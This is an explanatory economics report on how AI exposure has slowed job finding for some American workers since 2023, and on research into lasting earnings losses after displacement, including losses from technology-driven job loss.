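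Borovičková and Macaluso write that no earlier recession produced such a large gap between the two groups. The gap is now 11 points, which is not dramatically larger than the 9 points in the Great Recession of 2007–2009, when the falls were 19 and 10 points. Unusually, though, this gap opened without a recession, and people with patchier work histories were barely affected. That is hard to explain by a general shortage of jobs, which would normally hit both groups.

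Job-finding rates for workers with different levels of AI exposure moved together for years, then separated after 2023, falling most among the most exposed. The exposure measure, which the economist Michael Webb devised before ChatGPT existed, counts how many of an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI patents describe. Ahn and Carollo's measure is specific to language models. The two measures rank occupations differently, so it is reassuring that both show the same slowdown.

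### How much of the slowdown comes from AI

A large fall in a small group does not move the national figure much. In a follow-up, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, calculated each group's contribution to the overall decline. They used the unemployment outflow rate, the share of unemployed people who leave unemployment in a month, which includes those who give up looking as well as those who find work. The overall rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the unemployed:

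$$F_t = \sum_g w_{g,t}\, f_{g,t}$$

Here $f_{g,t}$ is group $g$'s outflow rate in month $t$ and $w_{g,t}$ is its share of all unemployed people. If workers who had been steadily employed in exposed occupations are 15 percent of the unemployed and their outflow rate falls by 12 percentage points, they lower the overall rate by 1.8 points. If less exposed workers are 60 percent of the unemployed and their rate falls by only 4 points, they lower the overall rate by 2.4 points.

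The real figures, for July 2023 to March 2026, follow a similar pattern. Steadily employed workers from exposed occupations had the steepest fall but account for at most about a third of the overall decline. Less exposed workers account for about half, and the largest contribution came from less exposed people with less steady work histories. Changes in who makes up the unemployed explain less than 3 percent of the decline.

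AI's direct effect probably accounts for less than a third of the slowdown, because exposed workers would have found jobs more slowly even without AI, as everyone else did. Indirect effects add to AI's share. A laid-off web developer who settles for a job in a shop, for example, fills a vacancy that a less exposed worker would otherwise have taken, and in the Richmond calculation that would count as a problem for less exposed workers. On balance, AI seems to explain less than half of the national slowdown, though it may be the main reason exposed workers have fared worse than others.

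Ahn and Carollo put a number on the national effect by estimating the change in the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains when the economy is neither booming nor in recession. Some of that unemployment exists because job seekers and vacancies don't match. In their model, mismatch grows as job seekers' chances of finding work become more unequal:

$$\Delta SU \approx \frac{U}{\alpha f \sqrt{2\pi}} \times \Delta\sigma$$

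$SU$ is the part of the unemployment rate due to mismatch, $U$ is the starting unemployment rate (4 percent), $f$ is the starting job-finding rate (0.3), and $\alpha$ is the sensitivity of hiring to the number of vacancies. $\Delta\sigma$ is the part of the increase since late 2022 in the spread of people's chances of finding work that exposure and adoption account for, estimated at 0.8 percentage points. The formula gives a rise in unemployment of 0.14 points with $\alpha$ at the preferred value of 0.3, and 0.09 points with $\alpha$ at 0.5.

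Their second method doesn't need this theory. They estimated the long-run trends in job loss and job finding for each group, removed the effects of the business cycle, and put the trends into the $s/(s+f)$ formula. The natural rate came out about 0.2 points higher by mid-2026, with highly exposed workers accounting for 0.17 of that. In a labor force of roughly 170 million, 0.2 points is about 340,000 people. The uncertainty is wide, and Ahn and Carollo treat the result more as a sign of upward risk than as a measurement. With both methods, the estimated effect of AI also includes the effects of anything else that has happened to the same workers since 2022.

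Much else has changed besides generative AI. Interest rates were already rising by November 2022, the peak from which Borovičková and Macaluso measure the fall in job finding. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations was already rising by then too. Similar gaps have opened before without generative AI. Borovičková and Macaluso saw one briefly in the early 2000s, which they link to the spread of personal computers. Kaymak, speaking at an event covered by the Business Journal Daily, said that young college graduates used to find jobs faster than young people with only a high school education, and that this pattern changed around 2000.

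Employers' accounts are mixed. In January 2026 the Federal Reserve's regional banks reported that AI had so far had a limited effect on employment, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). A staffing firm in the Boston district said AI was not a factor in larger companies' selective layoffs, while an IT services firm had paused its hiring plans while it considered using AI instead. A pause like that would make it harder for job seekers to find work, even if the firm laid nobody off and never bought any AI software.

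Economists also disagree about whether mismatch has grown. In May 2026, Goldman Sachs reported that the mismatch between workers and available jobs had fallen below its pre-pandemic level, and New York Fed economists found little link between overall AI exposure and falling job postings, according to Fortune (2026). But Ahn and Carollo found that AI-exposed workers' chances of finding a job have diverged from everyone else's. These findings can all hold if exposed workers are searching longer in fields where vacancies have not fallen especially fast, for example because employers have become choosier. If the New York Fed economists are right about postings, AI is probably not slowing these workers' searches mainly by reducing vacancies.

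Judging by the timing, interest rates explain the start of the slowdown better than its continuation. They peaked in 2023, but exposed workers' job-finding rates kept falling relative to others' well after that. Ahn and Carollo found that job finding and job switching began to recover in the first half of 2026 among highly exposed workers in high-adoption industries, and that vacancies per job seeker rose. A recovery while the models were improving quickly would be surprising if AI were steadily replacing these workers. They suggest that employers had held off hiring because they were unsure what AI could do, and that some of this uncertainty had lifted. That is still a guess, and their data end in May, before the jump in AI-attributed job cuts in November.

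Whatever the cause, people laid off now are looking for work at a bad time. Few workers are losing their jobs, but few firms are hiring, and Goldman expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*.

### Getting the old job back

Some employers find that they still need the people they let go. The most widely quoted figure comes from a June and July 2026 survey by SHL, a firm that sells tests and other tools for assessing staff. In that survey, 19.1 percent of American respondents said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them to return (Hong 2026, *'AI rebounding'*). The figure for the United States and Britain combined was 16 percent.

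The American figure can't be right for the workforce as a whole. About 160 million Americans work, so 19.1 percent would be more than 30 million people, four times the number displaced for any reason in three years and about 140 times the number of job cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. Either the people who answered were very unlike American workers in general, or many understood the question loosely, perhaps counting a task or project that software took over for a while. SHL also has an interest in the result because it sells assessments of people. Its executive Lucy Beaumont explained the reversals by saying that companies automate roles before they have assessed the people in them.

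Hong also reports a narrower July survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half. Among US hiring managers whose organizations had cut positions because of AI, 32 percent said they later had to bring back the same or similar roles. Robert Half earns money when firms hire, so it isn't a neutral source either, but its figure is at least possible. The figure is a share of managers, not jobs, so a company that cut a hundred positions and restored two would count the same as one that restored them all.

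Forty percent of the managers said that the work needed knowledge of the organization that AI could not replace, which favors the people who used to do it. But 39 percent cited business growth, and a growing firm can hire anybody. Ford's 350 veteran engineers included people it promoted from within, and Klarna told Fortune that it was hiring only a "small number" of skilled agents directly, for complex and sensitive cases. Neither figure shows how many people got their old jobs back.

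In the SHL survey, 51 percent of workers who were asked back wanted a substantial raise, 42 percent wanted written guarantees of job security, and 40 percent wanted to know how their employer would use AI in their role. These figures describe only what workers wanted, and displaced workers may have to accept less when there are few openings.

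## What happens to pay after a job loss, and why does the loss last?

Displaced workers who find new work usually earn less than they would have if they had kept their old jobs, and the gap can last for 20 years. Economists have measured it in several countries, mostly after mass layoffs, and broadly agree about its size but not about why it lasts. The cause matters because a worker who can no longer use a skill at work needs different help from one who lost an employer that paid unusually well.

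### How large the loss is

The 25 percent loss that Jacobson and colleagues found in Pennsylvania partly reflects a bad place and time to lose a job. Unemployment in 1982 and 1983 averaged 13.5 percent in Pittsburgh and 8.5 percent in Philadelphia. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that if the whole state had had a labor market as strong as Philadelphia's, the average long-term loss would have been 30 percent smaller, but still more than 17 percent.

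Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security earnings records from 1974 to 2008 to measure the effects of job loss across the whole United States. They studied men aged 50 or under who had worked for at least three years at an employer with 50 or more staff and left in a year when that employer was shrinking by at least 30 percent. They compared these men with similar men who stayed with their employers that year and for the next two. In the first year, men displaced during an economic expansion earned less than expected by 25 percent of their earlier pay, and those displaced in a recession by 39 percent. Ten to twenty years later, the losses were still about 10 percent for the first group and 15 to 20 percent for the second.

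Germany has a stronger safety net and less earnings inequality, but losses there look much the same. *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining, 2022) used social security records for 1975 to 2009 and matched each displaced man with a worker in the same year and industry who had nearly the same wages, education, age and tenure, at an establishment of similar size. The displaced men's earnings fell by almost 10,000 euros, slightly less than 30 percent, in the year they lost their jobs. Ten years later they still earned about 4,500 euros, or 15 percent, less than the matched workers.

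In the Cleveland Fed's simulation, the bias came from a comparison group that never loses a job. That bias can't explain the German result, because the twins could lose their own jobs later. It may still inflate the American estimate, since Davis and von Wachter's comparison group leaves out men who quit or lost jobs outside mass layoffs. Adding them back cuts the estimated loss by about a quarter.

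Researchers disagree about how evenly the losses are spread among workers. Davis and von Wachter report that the median American worker's loss was about as large as the average and lasted longer, so the average does not reflect only a few very large losses. Hanushek and colleagues found that after German plant closings, a minority of workers with catastrophic losses accounted for most of the average. Their study covers a different country, later layoffs and only five years of earnings, any of which could explain the difference.

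### What one layoff costs over 20 years

The following example uses an invented worker who earns $50,000 a year and loses his job in a mass layoff during an expansion. His percentage losses come from Davis and von Wachter: 25 percent in the first year, 18 percent in the third year (for a layoff when unemployment is 5 percent), and about 10 percent from the tenth year to the twentieth. The figures for the years in between are straight-line interpolations.

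Economists discount future losses, because money lost in 20 years matters less today than money lost now. Davis and von Wachter use a rate of 5 percent a year after inflation, so the total cost is

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{s=1}^{20} \frac{L_s}{1.05^{\,s-1}}$$

where $L_s$ is the loss in year $s$. A $5,000 loss in year 20 counts as just under $2,000.

| Year after the layoff | Loss as share of old pay | Loss in dollars | Discounted loss |
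|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| 2 | 21.5% | $10,750 | $10,240 |
| 3 | 18% | $9,000 | $8,160 |
| 4 to 9 | falls from 16.9% to 11.1% | $42,000 | $32,600 |
| 10 to 20 | 10% | $55,000 | $28,110 |
| Total | | $129,250 | about $91,600 |

The discounted total is 1.8 years of the old salary. Davis and von Wachter's average is 1.59 years for layoffs in expansions, or $79,500 for this worker, and 2.50 years for layoffs in recessions, or $125,000. The example gives a higher total than the expansion average partly because it holds the loss at 10 percent after year ten, while they let it keep shrinking. Women lost 1.5 years of earnings on average across expansions and recessions, compared with 1.7 for men.

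Only about a third of the cost in the table comes in the first three years, so a worker who finds a job within months can still face most of the loss. Benefits that stop at reemployment don't cover the earnings lost afterward. Schmieder and colleagues calculate that German unemployment insurance replaces only about 25 percent of displaced workers' lost earnings.

### Why pay does not catch up

A lasting loss is hard to explain in a simple model of the labor market. If employers pay people what their work is worth, a laid-off worker should lose some months of pay while searching and then earn about as much as before. Davis and von Wachter calculated the cost of job loss in several standard models of job search. In the basic versions it was about a tenth of what they had measured, and in a richer version, where people restart in low-paying jobs and climb back up, it was less than a quarter.

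Displaced workers can earn less because they work less or because their pay rate falls, so researchers separate the two. Schmieder and colleagues split German earnings into days worked and daily wages. Time out of work explained much of the loss in the first years but little of it later, when lower daily wages accounted for most of the gap. Daily wages can also fall because people work fewer hours a day, so *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) used hourly wages from Washington State. It found that earnings fell mainly because hourly pay dropped at the time of displacement and recovered slowly.

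#### A generous employer

Some firms pay more than others for the same worker. To estimate how much more, economists use a model that splits the logarithm of a wage into parts:

$$\ln w_{it} = \alpha_i + \psi_{J(i,t)} + \theta_t + x_{it}'\beta + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is what worker $i$ tends to earn anywhere, $\psi_{J(i,t)}$ is the premium paid by $i$'s employer $J$ in year $t$, $\theta_t$ is the general wage level that year, $x_{it}'\beta$ is the effect of experience, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what remains. The estimates of the premiums come from people who change jobs. If workers typically gain 10 percent when they move from firm A to firm B and lose 10 percent when they move from B to A, then B's premium is about 10 percent higher than A's.

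Researchers can then compare each displaced worker's old and new employers. If a worker's pay falls by 16 percent after a move from a firm with a 12 percent pay premium to one with a 2 percent premium, the change of employer accounts for about 10 points, and something else must explain the other 6.

Schmieder and colleagues attribute most of the average wage loss in Germany to lost employer premiums, and they cite similar results from other European countries by Bertheau and colleagues. In Washington, Lachowska and colleagues found that lost premiums explained only 17 percent of the loss. Seventy percent of the displaced workers there moved to employers whose premiums were at least as high as their old employer's, but their wages still fell substantially.

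Schmieder and colleagues partly reconciled the two results by sorting workers by how well their old employers had paid. This makes sense because workers can lose a large pay premium only if their old employer paid them one. Differences between the countries may also explain part of the gap, so the German share is a poor guide to what an American worker has lost.

#### A good match

Lachowska and colleagues attribute more than half of the wage loss to lost match effects. A match effect is the extra pay a worker earns at a particular employer, beyond what the worker earns elsewhere and what the employer pays others. For example, a claims handler might earn more at one insurer because the work there suits their unusual mix of abilities. People often find such a job only after trying several, and a laid-off worker has to start that search again without a job to fall back on.

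A good match is hard to distinguish statistically from skills that are useful at only one firm, such as knowing its customers or its old software, because both raise a worker's pay only at that employer. But a new employee can learn the new firm's customers and software, so if losing such skills were the main problem, displaced workers' pay should grow unusually fast in their new jobs. Jacobson and colleagues found that it grew no faster than it would have at the old firm. This is some evidence that the loss comes more from losing a good match, or an employer's pay premium, than from losing skills that workers can rebuild.

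#### Skills tied to an industry or occupation

Skills can also be specific to an industry or occupation rather than a firm. To test this, Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced manufacturing workers by the industry of their new job. Six years after the layoff, those who had found a job in the same narrowly defined industry earned 20 percent less than expected. Those who had moved to a different manufacturing industry earned 18 percent less, but those who had left manufacturing earned 38 percent less.

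The two groups that stayed in manufacturing lost nearly the same amount, which suggests that the loss did not come from skills specific to one industry, such as steelmaking. Workers who left manufacturing lost much more. They may have lost the use of general factory skills or the high pay that factories offered, and some may have left because no factory would hire them. In other sectors too, workers who returned to their old industry still lost 18 percent.

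Recovery also varies with the kind of job a worker moves to. A study by Neffke and colleagues, described in Manning and Aguirre's review, found that displaced workers who moved to more skilled occupations caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved to less skilled ones never did. Moving to a less skilled occupation is therefore a good warning sign of a permanent loss of earnings. It may not cause the loss, because employers offer the better jobs to people who would probably have recovered anyway.

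Manning and Aguirre also cite a finding that workers whose skills were 10 percentage points more transferable to other jobs had earnings losses 1 to 4 percent smaller. This modest effect fits the evidence that much of the loss comes from something other than skills.

#### Losing the next job too

A first layoff often leads to more. Davis and von Wachter report that displaced workers have less stable jobs and more volatile earnings for up to ten years, with repeated periods out of work and several changes of industry or occupation. They found no sign that laid-off workers accept lower pay in exchange for a steadier job. Displaced workers who quickly found a stable job in their old industry earned significantly more than those who didn't.

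Repeated job loss is partly a result of the other mechanisms, because a worker who loses a well-matched job becomes a recent hire somewhere else, and employers displace recent hires more often. Among American men, those with three to five years at a firm lost their jobs in mass layoffs considerably more often than those with six or more.

The evidence suggests that lost work time explains much of the drop in earnings at first, and lower hourly pay explains most of it later. Hourly pay falls in some places because workers lose the extra pay their old employer offered for similar work, and in others because they lose a job that suited their skills. Some people lose more pay by moving to less skilled work or being laid off again. Training can replace an outdated skill, but it can't bring back the extra pay or the good match.

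### Why a recession makes it worse

The earnings loss from a layoff rises steadily with the unemployment rate at the time. Davis and von Wachter estimate that a layoff at 9 percent unemployment instead of 5 percent increases the third-year loss from 18 to 26 percent of earnings, and the discounted 20-year loss from 1.6 to 2.5 years of pay. For men displaced when the rate was below 5 percent, the 20-year loss averaged about one year's pay. Losses for people laid off when unemployment is high start larger and shrink at about the same pace as losses for people laid off when it is low, so the gap never closes.

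Schmieder and colleagues found that pay losses differed between recessions and good times mainly because of who was hiring. Displaced workers moved to smaller establishments with lower pay premiums, and the drop in premiums was larger in recessions. In good times, firms may lay off mainly workers who can easily find another job, but changes in the kinds of workers and firms involved explained little of the difference.

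Pay losses also grow the longer a worker goes without a job, according to the published version of the German study (Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining, 2023). The earlier version suggests this is partly because workers take jobs at lower-paying employers, which accounted for almost half of the wage penalty for a long spell out of work, as that penalty varied over the business cycle. Someone who has searched for a year may have fewer good offers left to wait for.

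*Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* proposes instead that employers in skilled occupations raise their hiring standards when jobs are scarce, so an accountant who would have qualified for a similar post in a good year has to take less skilled work. As evidence, it cites job advertisements, which list higher requirements during downturns. This explanation fits the German data less well, because changes of occupation explained little of the extra pay loss in recessions there. Each explanation could be right for a different labor market.

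The United States in late 2026 has few layoffs and slow hiring, a combination these studies did not examine separately. When Davis and von Wachter controlled for the unemployment rate, whether the year counted as a recession made no significant difference to the loss in pay. That suggests the difficulty of finding work matters more than whether there is a recession. If so, workers from AI-exposed occupations, who are finding jobs more slowly, could earn less later even without a recession. Nobody has yet followed them for long enough to know.

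### Who is in these studies

Employers choose whom to lay off, and they may choose people whose pay was going to stagnate anyway. Comparing workers' earnings with their own earlier earnings removes permanent differences between people, but not differences in how their pay would have changed. Von Wachter, Song and Manchester, whose estimates Davis and von Wachter build on, therefore compared everyone who had worked at a shrinking firm, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms, so that managers' choices about whom to keep would not affect the comparison.

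Suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent of the staff at shrinking firms lose their jobs, and that average earnings across all the staff fall by 8 percent relative to other firms. If the layoff did not affect the people who stayed, the loss per displaced worker is

$$\frac{8\%}{0.40} = 20\%$$

The actual calculation gave results very similar to the main estimates, so selection within firms probably explains little of the lasting pay loss. The assumption about workers who stayed is questionable, though, because in Pennsylvania they fell behind too. Subtracting their losses gives a smaller estimate, which is the right one for the cost of losing the job, while the larger estimate is the right one for the cost of everything that went wrong at the firm.

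A bigger limitation is that most displaced workers differ from those in these studies. Only 31 to 36 percent of male workers aged 50 or under in the industries covered met Davis and von Wachter's conditions on tenure and firm size. More than half of the Americans displaced between 2023 and 2025 had held the lost job for less than three years, and many people lose jobs at small firms or in layoffs too small to count as mass layoffs.

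Workers who have been at a firm for only a year or so probably lose less, because they have had little time to build up skills or find a good match there. Davis and von Wachter report slightly smaller losses for men with three to five years of tenure than for men with six or more, and losses that are not negligible even for those with less than three. Surveys that include layoffs of every size have also found large and lasting losses, so these losses do not depend on the layoff being large.

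The 2026 displaced-worker survey covers these people, but its pay figures aren't enough to determine how large their losses are. Davis and von Wachter note that this survey tends to show smaller losses than earnings records do, partly because it has no comparison group and misses earnings lost while people are out of work.

Whether young workers lose less depends on how researchers measure the loss. In Davis and von Wachter's estimates, men displaced in their twenties lost the equivalent of 2.1 years of their earlier pay over 20 years, while men displaced in their forties lost 1.8 years' worth over 15 years. As a share of what they would have earned, the younger men lost less, 9.8 percent compared with 15.9 percent. A young worker's loss looks larger in years of earlier pay because his old salary was low and much of the loss consists of raises he never got.

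Jacobson and colleagues found that age only slightly affected how much pay workers lost, but their sample had no workers with short tenure. Manning and Aguirre's review includes a study of young displaced men whose initial loss of 18.3 percent had fallen to 9.1 percent after five years.

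## Is it harder to recover when technology took the job?

Most long-run studies of lost pay follow everyone who left a shrinking employer, whether it lost customers or replaced workers with machines. Researchers who have tried to isolate the job losses caused by technology mostly find a harder recovery, though how much harder depends on how they define those losses. The extra loss seems to depend less on the reason for the layoff than on the state of the occupation afterward. People whose occupation has shrunk or adopted new tools often have to take a different kind of work that pays less.

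### When employers ask for new skills

Few datasets record why a particular job disappeared. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, therefore measured how much each occupation had changed. Using nearly all the vacancies posted online in the United States, they calculated the share in each occupation that asked for computer or software skills. Their measure of technological change is the rise in that share between 2007 and 2017, which was largest in fields such as engineering, business and protective services, and smallest in fields such as transport and food preparation. They then matched this measure, by occupation, to the jobs that people in the government's displaced-worker survey had lost.

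Among 6,742 people who had found work again, those from fast-changing occupations had lost more earnings. In their *Online Appendix* (2022), Braxton and Taska report that one standard deviation more change, roughly the distance between an average occupation and one in the top sixth, went with earnings about 3.5 percent lower after the job loss. It also went with a chance of moving to a lower-paying occupation that was 14.6 percentage points higher; about a third of the whole sample made such a move. Workers one standard deviation above the average were unemployed only about a day and a half longer than workers one standard deviation below it. Workers in fast-changing occupations were no more likely to lose their jobs.

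Nearly all of the extra loss fell on people who changed occupation, so dividing the earnings effect by the effect on downward moves gives a rough price for such a move:

$$\frac{0.0345}{0.146} \approx 0.24$$

That is 24 log points, or about 21 percent of pay. The figure is too high if some of the loss had other causes, such as moves between occupations that pay about the same.

Braxton and Taska explain the pattern with a small model. New software arrives in an occupation. Employers require it in the jobs they create and pay more for it, while existing staff carry on with the old tools for as long as their jobs last. A layoff ends that arrangement. People who know the software get one of the new jobs, and everyone else has to apply to a less demanding occupation. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the displaced workers must switch and lose a fraction $\eta$ of their pay, while the rest gain a fraction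 $\gamma$. The average displaced worker loses money when

$$\pi\,\eta > (1-\pi)\,\gamma \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \pi > \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\eta}$$

With a 5 percent gain for those who stay and a 20 percent loss for those who switch, the average turns negative once more than a fifth switch. An occupation can therefore prosper while people who lose their jobs in it do badly. In the data, the fast-changing occupations were not shrinking, and their average pay rose faster than elsewhere.

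Some of the details fit the model well. People who found work within seven weeks lost about as much as people who searched for longer, which suggests that they had fallen behind while still employed, not during the search. Nearly 80 percent of workers who switched out of the most exposed occupations moved to one that required fewer computer skills, compared with about 30 percent of those who switched out of the least exposed. Braxton and Taska also found a similar effect, though less than half as large, using newspaper job advertisements from 1982 to 2000.

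The best-known result is that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after a job loss. Researchers can't observe what displaced workers would have lost if skill requirements had stood still, so they have to estimate it. In an earlier version of the work, in Braxton (2020), *Essays on Macroeconomics and Labor Economics*, Braxton and Taska built a simulated labor market that produced realistic losses. When they removed technological change from it, about half of the loss disappeared. They attributed the other half to the loss of skills that are useful in only one occupation.

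These shares are hard to reconcile with evidence from Washington State, where Lachowska and colleagues attribute more than two-thirds of the pay loss to losing a good match between worker and employer and to losing the premium some employers pay. But the two explanations may overlap. Someone who is expert in a firm's old system earns more there than they would elsewhere, and Lachowska and colleagues' method would count that as a good match. Some of the loss they attribute to matches could therefore come from an outdated skill that only one employer still paid for.

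### When machines do the work

Braxton and Taska studied software that makes people with the right skills more productive, but technology that does the work itself could be harsher on workers. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the two kinds of technology by matching patent text to descriptions of job tasks. In US administrative records, both kinds predicted slower earnings growth for people already in the affected jobs. Labor-saving technology predicted lower earnings and more job loss for all workers. Technology that complements labor mainly hurt older or highly paid workers, even though total employment and wages in their occupations rose.

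The most direct evidence on automation comes from the Netherlands, where researchers can see how much each firm spends on it. Firms tend to automate in bursts, so *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) compares outcomes for a firm's existing workers around a burst with those for workers whose firms had none at the time. A 2020 version of the paper covers all private non-financial sectors from 2000 to 2016.

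After a burst of automation, workers became more likely to leave the firm. Over five years, the firm's existing workers lost wages equal to 9 percent of one year's earnings, mostly because they worked fewer days. In an earlier version, *Automatic Reaction*, Bessen and colleagues report that wage rates changed little and that benefits made up only part of the loss.

The loss of 9 percent of a year's pay is an average over everyone the firm employed, including people who kept their jobs, so it is not directly comparable to the much larger losses after mass layoffs. If automation pushed out 10 workers in every 100 and nobody else lost anything, each of the 10 would have lost 90 percent of a year's pay over five years. That is close to the loss of roughly one year's pay over the same period that Davis and von Wachter's figures imply for American men after a mass layoff in good times. If automation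 pushed out only 5 in 100, each would have lost 1.8 years' pay. The Dutch average is therefore compatible with severe losses for a few people. It could also hide lower wages among those who left, because a pay cut for one worker in ten changes the average wage very little.

Automation at these firms displaced far fewer people than a mass layoff does, and it did so more gradually. No one announces a closure, so it may be less visible.

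Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when Dutch firms invested in computers. Braxton and Taska found that computers did cost American workers money, but the two results are compatible. Bessen and colleagues measured whether a firm's own spending pushes its workers out, and spending on computers did not. Braxton and Taska also found that workers in occupations with fast-rising software requirements were no more likely to lose their jobs. These workers lost money only when they had to find another job, whatever the reason the old one ended.

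### When the occupation is shrinking

*Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study that Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels published in April 2026. They used government surveys that had followed more than 20,000 Americans for decades, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, Mei and Rindels identified the occupations where technology had reduced employment most sharply, and they counted people who lost a job in one of those occupations as displaced by technology.

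This classification counts a typist whose employer went bankrupt as displaced by technology, and leaves out a worker in a growing occupation who lost the job to a machine. Mistakes like these make the two groups more alike and probably reduce the measured difference between them. Other mistakes could inflate it, because imports also shrank many factory occupations in these decades. If some of those occupations are on the list, trade explains part of the difference.

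Workers from the disrupted occupations took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a job, the same delay that Goldman's October study found for people from AI-exposed jobs. When they started the new job, their real earnings had also fallen by over 3 percent more than those of other displaced workers. Over the ten years after losing their jobs, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

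To see what that means in dollars, take three people who each earn $50,000, and assume that the one who never loses a job gets a 20 percent real raise over ten years:

| | Real growth over ten years | Pay after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Never displaced | 20% | $60,000 |
| Displaced, other occupation | 15% | $57,500 |
| Displaced, disrupted occupation | 10% | $55,000 |

The 5-point gap between the two displaced groups is the more trustworthy figure because everyone in both groups had lost a job. The Cleveland Fed's simulation showed that comparing laid-off workers with people who never lose a job makes any layoff look worse than it was. Some of the 5 points could still reflect differences between workers in shrinking occupations and workers in stable ones.

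In a recession, the gap between the two displaced groups widened by about three weeks of unemployment, 5 points in the risk of becoming unemployed again, and 5 points in the risk of leaving the labor force. Firms tend to cut routine jobs in downturns, so workers from these occupations may have to compete for jobs with many people who have the same experience.

Goldman found a longer job search and Braxton and Taska did not. The most likely reason is that Goldman selected occupations with falling employment, where there are fewer openings, while employment was steady in Braxton and Taska's fast-changing occupations. The economist Sarah Bana points out that the national unemployment rate can hide large differences between occupations in how hard it is to find work. Results in older research also depended on how technological change was measured. The Chicago Fed's *The impact of technology on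 displacement* reports that displaced workers were less likely to find new jobs in industries where computer use or research spending had increased. The link disappeared with measures based on productivity or computer investment.

### When the decline takes decades

An occupation can shrink without layoffs if employers stop replacing people who retire or move on. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) studied how slow decline affects workers by tracking Swedes from 1985, when all of them were working, to 2013, whether or not they ever lost a job. They counted an occupation as declining if its US employment had fallen by at least 25 percent since the mid-1980s. They took those figures from US government handbooks, which they also used to check that technology was a likely cause. The same occupations did badly in Sweden.

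Over 28 years, people who started in a declining occupation earned about 5 percent less in total than people of the same age, sex, education, income and location in other occupations. They earned about 2 percent less than similar people in similar occupations and industries. These losses equal between seven and seventeen months of average pay. Edin and colleagues consider them an upper limit, because workers in the comparison group probably gained from the same technologies.

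The losses were small mainly because many people left the shrinking occupations in time. When an occupation's employment fell by 10 percent relative to others, its 1985 workers were 7 to 9.5 percent less likely to still be in it in 2013, but their total earnings fell only about 1 percent. Sweden's strong unions and large public retraining programs probably helped. Edin and colleagues also found modest losses in American data, though those estimates are noisier.

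Workers in the lowest-paid third of their occupation did much worse than average, losing 8 to 11 percent of their earnings. Edin and colleagues explain that a simple theory predicts the opposite. If typing jobs disappear and anyone can become a cashier, the best typists should lose the most, because few of them will be equally good cashiers. The theory fits the data better if we assume that changing occupation takes time and effort, but less for people who will be good at the new work. Some people also lose their jobs before they have chosen to leave. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the working time lost, and retraining for just under a tenth.

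Telephone operators are a clearer case. In the early twentieth century, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches across more than half of the US telephone network. Cities changed over at different times, and *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used those differences to estimate the effect on young women's work.

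Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, yet the young women who entered the labor market afterward were about as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts had been. Growth in clerical and lower-skilled service work, some of it in new kinds of jobs, made up for the lost switchboard positions. But the women who were already operators when their city changed over were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paying occupations or not working at all. Feigenbaum and Gross traced these women from one census to the next with genealogical records, because most women changed their surname when they married.

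A girl leaving school after the changeover could look at who was hiring and learn to type. An operator of 28 had already spent years on a skill that was now worth little, and she had to compete for office jobs with school leavers who had the right training and would accept a beginner's wage. This is my reading of the mechanism, and the census data can't confirm it. Whatever the mechanism, total employment among young women held up, so that figure alone doesn't show what happened to the operators.

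Automation that spreads slowly across a country can still be abrupt for the workers it affects. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross note that telephone operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and that the company took nearly a century to fully automate their work with technology developed in the 1880s. Such delays, which economists sometimes treat as time to adjust, could help an operator only if she knew when her own exchange would change over and had other work to go to.

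### Why a step down lasts

Most of the American evidence shows occupational downgrading, a move to less skilled or lower-paid work. Mei and Rindels found that workers from disrupted occupations moved into more routine jobs with less analytical work, because the technology that removed their old jobs had also made their skills less valuable elsewhere.

In a study by Neffke and colleagues, reviewed by Manning and Aguirre, the displaced workers who never caught up were those who had moved to less skilled jobs.

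Suppose a bookkeeper earned $50,000 and could have expected raises of 2 percent a year. After a layoff she becomes a receptionist at $38,000, also with 2 percent raises. She is 24 percent behind at the start and 24 percent behind twenty years later, because nothing in the new job makes up the difference. If she had instead become a junior payroll analyst at $46,000, with raises of 3.5 percent as she learned, she would have caught up after $t$ years, where

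$$46{,}000 \times 1.035^{\,t} = 50{,}000 \times 1.02^{\,t}, \qquad t \approx 5.7$$

A worker who takes a pay cut can still recover if the new job leads to higher pay later. Pay data from soon after the layoff would show both women behind and would not be enough to tell them apart for certain.

Workers who move up the occupational ladder after a layoff already differed from those who move down. Forsythe (2018) found that nearly a third of displaced workers move up, and that the direction depends strongly on their earlier pay relative to others in their occupation. Those with low pay for their occupation tended to move down, and those with high pay tended to move up. The same pattern held for workers who had not lost a job, so some of the people who fell behind permanently in Neffke and colleagues' study would probably have lost ground without a layoff. This is unlikely to explain all of the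 loss, because Braxton and Taska found larger losses in fast-changing occupations both for workers who had earned more than their occupation's median and for those who had earned less.

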